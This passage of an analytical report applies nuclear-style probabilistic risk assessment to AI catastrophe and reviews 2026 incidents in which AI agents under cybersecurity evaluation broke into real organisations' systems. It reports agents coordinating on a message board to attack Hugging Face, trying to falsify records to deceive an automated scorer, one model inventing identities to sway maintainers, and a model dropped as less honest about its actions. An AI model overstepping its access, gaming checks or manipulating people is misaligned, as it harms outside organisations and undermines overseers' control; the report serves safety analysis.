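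Jackson, Raman and some of their co-authors had proposed a different method for cyber threats, a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that feed into it. It can represent dependence directly, but the number of probabilities it needs grows quickly with the number of inputs. A yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no inputs requires 1,024 probabilities. A standard network also cannot contain loops, such as attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

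### The European requirement

Some developers have already promised to do this kind of modelling by signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which asks for systemic risk modelling from providers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and the field has not agreed on what they are.

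A developer could therefore argue that an analysis meets the standard even if it treats every step as independent, since most published models do the same. Japan's nuclear regulator gave plant owners similar discretion, and TEPCO left tsunamis out of its analysis.

The recent papers discuss these weaknesses openly. The most direct assessment comes from Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts to list the unsolved problems.

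| Work | Completeness | Dependence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Searches by system property; advises a margin for risks nobody has thought of | Looks for harms that need several capabilities at once | Compares the analysis with test results, which show only the least a system can do |
| Touzet and colleagues | Finds that public scenarios cover one type of risk at a time and seldom reach the final harm | Finds that public estimates tend to overlook it; reviews methods for including it | Proposes comparison with trials, incidents and forecasts |
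| Jackson and colleagues | Suggest that many current methods give lower bounds; nobody has an objective test for a sufficient set of scenarios | Find that most models assume independence, which is "rarely justified" | Find no outcomes to test against; propose checking separate parts of a model |

### Which way the errors run

When an analyst leaves a path out of a fault tree, the sum loses a term that can't be negative, so the total is too low if the rest of the tree is right. Leaving out a safeguard has the opposite effect, because it removes an event from an AND gate and makes the estimate for that path too high.

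Assuming independence can make the total too high or too low. Jackson and colleagues point out that an AI's abilities tend to rise together, so one that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts give equal odds that an AI is weak at all of them, with a 20 per cent chance of success at each, or strong at all of them, with an 80 per cent chance at each. The whole attack then has a 16 per cent chance of success. Treating the steps as independent and multiplying their average chances of 50 per cent gives only 3 per cent.

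Dependence between steps can also make a path less likely. Carlsmith thought that a damaging failure could lead to recalls, new laws or international bans, which would make the next step harder for the AI. Suppose each of two steps has a 50 per cent chance on its own. Multiplying gives 25 per cent, but if success at the first step alarms people enough to cut the chance of the second to 10 per cent, the chance of both is 5 per cent.

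If five attack routes each have an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent. If all five depend on one capability and succeed or fail together, that chance is only 10 per cent. Shared causes make each long path more likely to succeed, but they also make the paths overlap, which lowers the chance that at least one succeeds. An analyst cannot know in advance which effect is larger.

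Modelling every correlation is not practical either. With ten uncertain quantities, an analyst would have to estimate 45 pairwise correlations, each of them uncertain too. Jackson and colleagues therefore favour several smaller models over one large one. They argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions should increase confidence, but that is reasonable only if the builders did not all start from the same list of scenarios.

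### Reasons to doubt that the record carries over

The most obvious difference between AI and reactors is that AI lacks an accident record. Under the rule used for testing software, three years without a catastrophe would show only that the rate is below about one a year, with 95 per cent confidence. Those years would also provide little evidence about later, more capable systems.

Rasmussen's team had no core melts to count either, but it could borrow failure rates for pumps and valves from other industries. A benchmark score is a poor substitute for a failure rate because it shows whether a system has an ability, not how often anyone would use it to cause harm. A system may also have abilities that testers fail to draw out. Trials that measure how much an AI helps novices can test one step of an attack model, but not the others. Jackson and colleagues add that attacks without AI are becoming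 harder to find, so researchers may lose the baseline for measuring the AI's contribution.

Systems that adapt are a deeper problem because, unlike a sticking valve, they can look for the weakest point. Suppose a set of safeguards has 100 possible gaps, each open 1 per cent of the time. A fault that strikes one place at random gets through 1 per cent of the time, but an attacker or an AI that can try all 100 gets through whenever any gap is open, which is 63 per cent of the time if the gaps are independent.

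Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phishing attacker who learns from 100 failed attempts before making the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent and identical will underestimate the chance of an eventual break-in. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. The reactor record is of little help here because WASH-1400 left out sabotage, the reactor hazard most like a deliberate opponent.

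The reactor analysts also had physics to organise their list, which guaranteed that at least the top of their tree was complete. No comparable law sorts every route to harm from a general-purpose AI into a few classes. Its developers also cannot break it down into parts with known failure rates, as they could a power grid. They train the model on data, and its behaviour can change with further training.

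Finally, an AI may share weaknesses with the AI that guards it. Barrett and Baum list AI systems that restrain other AI systems as a possible means of containment. Suppose two AI monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one in 10,000. If shared training causes half of each monitor's failures, and those failures happen together, both miss about one in 200. The half is an invented figure, but developers who use copies of one model would probably have to assume a higher one, as with the two Ariane navigation units.

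Risk estimates can have the same fault when language models stand in for human experts, because a weakness that makes AI dangerous might also make it bad at estimating the danger. Jackson and colleagues recommend checking such estimates against human experts and outside data, although they acknowledge that human experts disagree too.

### What could still carry over

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI is less exceptional than many of its researchers believe. They studied accidents including Challenger, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, and concluded that people had often known of the hazards but failed to act because of organisational, political or economic pressure. They see the same conditions in AI development, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and managers who don't want bad news. They also criticise multiplying low failure probabilities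 for separate components, because it gives a false sense of control.

The engineering record partly supports Kroll and her colleagues. TEPCO had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres but did not protect its plant against one, and engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had warned about operators stopping coolant injection. But AECL did not know about the programming error in the Therac-25, so better management of known hazards would not have been enough there. Kroll and her colleagues also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and concentrate on harm from systems already in use. Their evidence therefore supports applying the lessons about organisations more than it supports applying reactor statistics to a superintelligence.

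A second argument for using PRA is that it exposed real weaknesses in reactors even when reviewers doubted its totals. The two check valves at Surry were dangerous whether the plant's core damage frequency was 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻³. For AI, Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may give very different estimates of yearly damage and still identify the same safeguard as the one that would reduce it most. A developer deciding where to spend money needs that ranking more than the total damage estimate.

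The Surry analysts, however, had drawings of the plant. Nobody has a comparable drawing of the inside of a large AI model, but its developer has one of what surrounds it: the computers it runs on, the accounts it can use, the monitors, and the staff who can shut it down. An analyst could assume that the model will attempt something dangerous, as Leveson and Turner's advice on software suggests, and ask what else must fail before anyone is hurt. If one further failure would be enough (a cut set of order one), that weakness would be worth repairing without any estimate of how often the model misbehaves. This method covers only harm that has to pass through the developer's own systems, and it does not help once attackers have a copy of the model.

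Some published arguments for PRA are too favourable. Wisakanto and colleagues write that PRA gained prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme, although NASA abandoned its numerical risk estimates in those years. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the improvement in nuclear and aviation safety. This is plausible, but training and equipment also improved over the same decades, and nobody has separated the effects.

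Touzet's group also found that all five industries it studied combine probabilities with firm guarantees against the worst events. Reactor designers, for instance, must show that the safety systems still work after any single failure. The group doubts that developers can give strong guarantees about current AI models, because developers cannot explain in detail how the models work. Decisions about AI safety would therefore have to rely more on risk estimates than decisions about reactor safety do, with less evidence behind those estimates.

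### One in a million and 5 per cent

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula shows how much this matters for a particular claim. The table applies it to a hypothetical developer's calculation that its AI has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and to Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent. It assumes that each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. Nobody has data on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound, so the table tries three values.

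| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound | Corrected value of the one-in-a-million claim | Corrected value of the 5 per cent claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 4.5% |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 5.5% |

The correction raises the developer's risk estimate by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and nearly all of the corrected value comes from the possibility of error. It changes Carlsmith's estimate by about a tenth. If a regulator accepted a risk of one in 10,000, the developer's AI would pass easily before the correction but be borderline at best after it, and Carlsmith's scenario would fail in both cases.

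An omitted path has the same effect. Suppose each analyst missed an independent route to catastrophe with a probability of 1 per cent. Carlsmith's 5 per cent would rise to just under 6 per cent, while the developer's one in a million would rise to about one in 100. In general, a missing path of probability x multiplies an estimate p by about 1 + x/p. A missing path with a probability of one in a million would therefore double the developer's figure, but doubling Carlsmith's would take one with a probability of about 5 per cent.

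To rely on the small claim, the developer would need to be extremely confident in its own analysis. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent when the argument is unsound, the risk from error exceeds the calculated risk unless the developer is more than 99.99 per cent sure the argument is sound.

Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent could also be badly wrong, but in his case doubt can lower the figure as well as raise it. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that his argument is unsound, and who sees a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is, should put the risk at about 0.3 per cent. Slight doubt has much less effect, since a critic must think the argument at least as likely to be unsound as sound to halve the estimate. Carlsmith had already allowed for some error. He thought that detailed visions of the future are usually wrong and that his friends and colleagues were unusually worried about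 AI, and he tried to reflect both doubts in his probabilities. Applying the formula to his total therefore counts some of the same doubt twice.

An AI catastrophe might be very unlikely even if the developer's analysis is wrong, perhaps because the system is too weak to cause one. If the chance were one in a million in that case too, the estimate would need no correction. But the claim that the system is too weak could also be unsound, and it rests on tests that can miss capabilities.

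## AI incidents of 2026 as a check on safety assessments

In 2026, AI systems from several companies broke into the computers of real organisations during pre-release tests of what the systems could do. None of the break-ins was a catastrophe, but in each one an AI went beyond the task its developer had intended and gained access to systems that should have been closed to it. Many models of AI catastrophe include those steps, so analysts can treat the break-ins as precursors and ask which assumption failed in each.

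### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and on 26 August it published a technical report. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can find and use security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) to contain them. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells with more safeguards, did the rest.

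By 13 July the models had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI received the alert that led it to the cause, and the next day it connected the alert to the intrusion.

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the models' behaviour, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each with a separate task). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

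OpenAI had assumed that each agent would work alone and that none could reach the internet. Both assumptions depended on an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI had set up the service partly so that agents would not have to contact the internet directly, but every agent could use it and it had an outside connection. Like the basements at Fukushima Daiichi, it was a single place where several protections could fail together.

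The agents' failures were correlated. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so fewer than one in 25 took part in the attack. But among 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. An analyst who had tested agents one at a time would have measured a rate closer to the low figure, or lower still, and would have had no reason to expect the high one.

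### A rare combination of events

OpenAI attributes the behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept working for a long time, and messages from other agents. This description makes the breach sound less likely than it was, because each of these led to the next. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the board.

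Having an impossible task and a very long time to work on it seems to have been an "error-forcing context" for these models, as the misleading water level was for the operators at Three Mile Island. An analyst could have looked for this context in advance, because the ExploitGym paper had said that some tasks might be impossible and OpenAI had its own record of which ones no model had solved.

The two investigations disagree about the motive. OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to find solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the automated scorer worked, since many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. Keeping solutions off the internet would remove much of the motive if OpenAI is right, but little of it if Wijk and colleagues are.

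The outside account is based on far more detail about the agents' reasoning, but its analysis relied on one of the two models under investigation. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and it could not rule out that the model had misled it.

### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI had several warnings. Agents first reached the internet through the package service on 26 May, during training, and around that time an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and fixed the flaws they found, and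 OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July response did not know of the message board or understand its significance. Yet the responders of 27 June had known about it eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs.

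This resembles the period before Three Mile Island, when people in different offices each knew part of the warning from Davis-Besse. The incident only partly meets the test for a danger that was found but not acted on, because OpenAI did repair the flaws it knew about. But it still assumed that agents could safely share the service, and within days the agents had found other ways to misuse it.

### Tests with an open connection

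OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, dating back to April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By publication, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

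Irregular, an outside testing firm, ran the environments where this happened. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies, the test machines had an internet connection that neither company knew about. Anthropic had also told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, so the models mistook the real systems they found for part of the exercise.

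If an analyst had listed this accident beforehand, the cut set might have been

assumed: real break-in = connection left open × model chooses to attack a real system

The model's own judgement would have counted as a second barrier, but the same false belief about the connection weakened both barriers. It led staff to leave the machines unguarded and the models to think that nothing they reached was real. The models' judgement still worked in one case, when an unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself otherwise, and Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a real system and carried on. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

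Six runs in 141,006 is one in 23,500, a poor estimate of how often a Claude model would break in. The break-ins required an open connection, and Anthropic does not say how many of the runs had one. If only 1,000 did, the rate among them would be about one in 170. Four of the six runs also came from one test, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so they are closer to one event than to four.

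### One testing firm, three companies

In early August Meta reported a similar case, though the public evidence about it is thin. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a company statement saying that a misconfiguration by Irregular gave one of Meta's models internet access during a test, and that the model exploited a security flaw at another company. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026), names the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

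ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular also ran the environment in an OpenAI incident separate from the Hugging Face breach. Three competing companies had therefore relied on one supplier. An assessment of any one company would have treated its testing arrangements as separate from the others', much as analysts assessed one reactor at a time at sites where several reactors shared equipment.

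This does not show that Irregular was less careful than other testing firms, because a firm that tests models for most of the leading developers will appear in many of their incidents even if its error rate is ordinary. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes Irregular as saying that the problem was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that it had no open issues. Meta attributed the error to Irregular, while Anthropic said it would handle the repairs as if it were responsible.

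Closing the connection would not remove every risk. ComplexDiscovery describes a test in which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real software maintainers. AISI said the attempts failed and that it found no harm. Its containment worked as designed, so the assumption that failed was that agents would keep to their task.

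### What the earlier frameworks covered

In May 2026, two months before the breach, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The framework applies to models the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally" where the risk comes from an AI getting around oversight. A research model under test, never intended for release, was at best on the edge of that scope.

Anthropic included the results of hacking tests in the system card, or safety document, for Mythos 5. These results indicate what the model could do in the wrong hands but do not measure the danger of running the tests. After the break-ins, Anthropic wrote that a test range with only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk" and that it needed to change how it modelled such threats.

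Both companies seem to have treated testing mainly as a way to measure risk, although testers remove safeguards that customers' versions have. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its released coding product reduced the models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of up to 100. A correct risk estimate for the released product could therefore be 100 times too low for the laboratory. WASH-1400 had a similar gap for reactors shut down for refuelling.

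The causes can be sorted by the assumption that failed.

| Cause | Where | Failed assumption | Nearest kind of miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human configuration error | Anthropic, Meta | Test machines had no internet access | Omitted or underrated |
| Shared supplier | Anthropic, Meta, the separate OpenAI case | Each company's tests could fail only separately | Wrongly independent |
| Testing outside the model boundary | All of them | The main danger begins at deployment | Omitted |
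| Agents acting together | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Each agent works alone | Wrongly independent |
| Warnings before the breach | OpenAI, Hugging Face | Repairing the known flaws was enough | Found, partly acted on |

The classifications in the last column are approximate. The four kinds of miss were defined for an assessment that lists cut sets and gives them probabilities, but the companies' accounts describe controls and expectations instead. Without a list of cut sets, nobody can tell whether Anthropic overlooked the possibility of an open connection or considered it and judged it unlikely. "Wrongly independent" here means only that engineers designed the tests as though the failures were separate.

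### Few events, mostly self-reported

Most of this evidence comes from companies reporting on themselves. Anthropic found its incidents only because it looked for them, so a developer with no reported incidents may not have looked. The published cases are also a small part of the total. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

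OpenAI also set the limits of the outside investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say the formal period began on 26 June, but almost all of their data came from 7 July or later. The account of the missed warnings therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would prefer a wider inquiry that traces the behaviour to particular training runs and checks whether the planned remedies address its causes.

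Reactor analysts had failure rates for the equipment that still worked after a precursor, but nobody has such rates for the barriers between the Hugging Face breach and a catastrophe. The agents were pursuing a test score, and in the cases that Wijk's team saw, they tried to falsify records to deceive the automated scorer, not people. The investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". There is good evidence that it was a major warning shot, but the claim that it might be the last is a forecast about later systems.

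### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI had stopped all work with the research model by 25 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by 18 August OpenAI had also paused other work in which models could run code or use the internet. It also reports that OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, was on hold. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), another AI-generated summary, reports that Anthropic also halted training for a time.

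Despite these measures, another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error in September. The company paused training of its most capable models.

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a more formal check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and note that the concept originated in safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

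Some of the proposals closely match the July failures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists a proposal that the developer attack its own sandboxes and every service a model could touch during training, which would include a shared package service. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, adds that several senior managers should each be able to veto a run, and that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

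The automatic pause would not have helped on 27 June, because staff answered that alert and decided to let the test continue. A veto would have helped only if the warnings had reached someone who held one. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, but the breach happened during an evaluation, even though the message boards had first appeared in training. By 18 November OpenAI was describing a broader scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers containment during research, monitoring of models used inside the company, and protection against misuse after release.

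A safety case can have the same gaps as a fault tree. A team that believed in June that its agents were isolated would have written that down as a premise. But a reviewer of a safety case can ask for the evidence behind each premise, and asking for proof that the agents could not communicate might have brought the May observations to light. That depends on reviewers who want to know the answer. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned. Robinson thought the companies were not nearly careful enough, and that rules and laws would not be sufficient without a change of culture.

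### Outside checks and near misses

Before OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. The Straits Times also reports that METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year, which was published on 22 October. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

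Analysts found these weaknesses before an accident, as they did with the check valves at Surry. An internal assessment also led OpenAI to cancel a release. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint body for safety standards by early 2027.

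On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask developers to work with independent auditors, to restart a run only when senior leaders accept the risk, and to tell the government about near misses as well as incidents. Near-miss reports would supply the data for a precursor programme like the one for reactors, but AI developers can choose whether to report, whereas reactor owners were required to.
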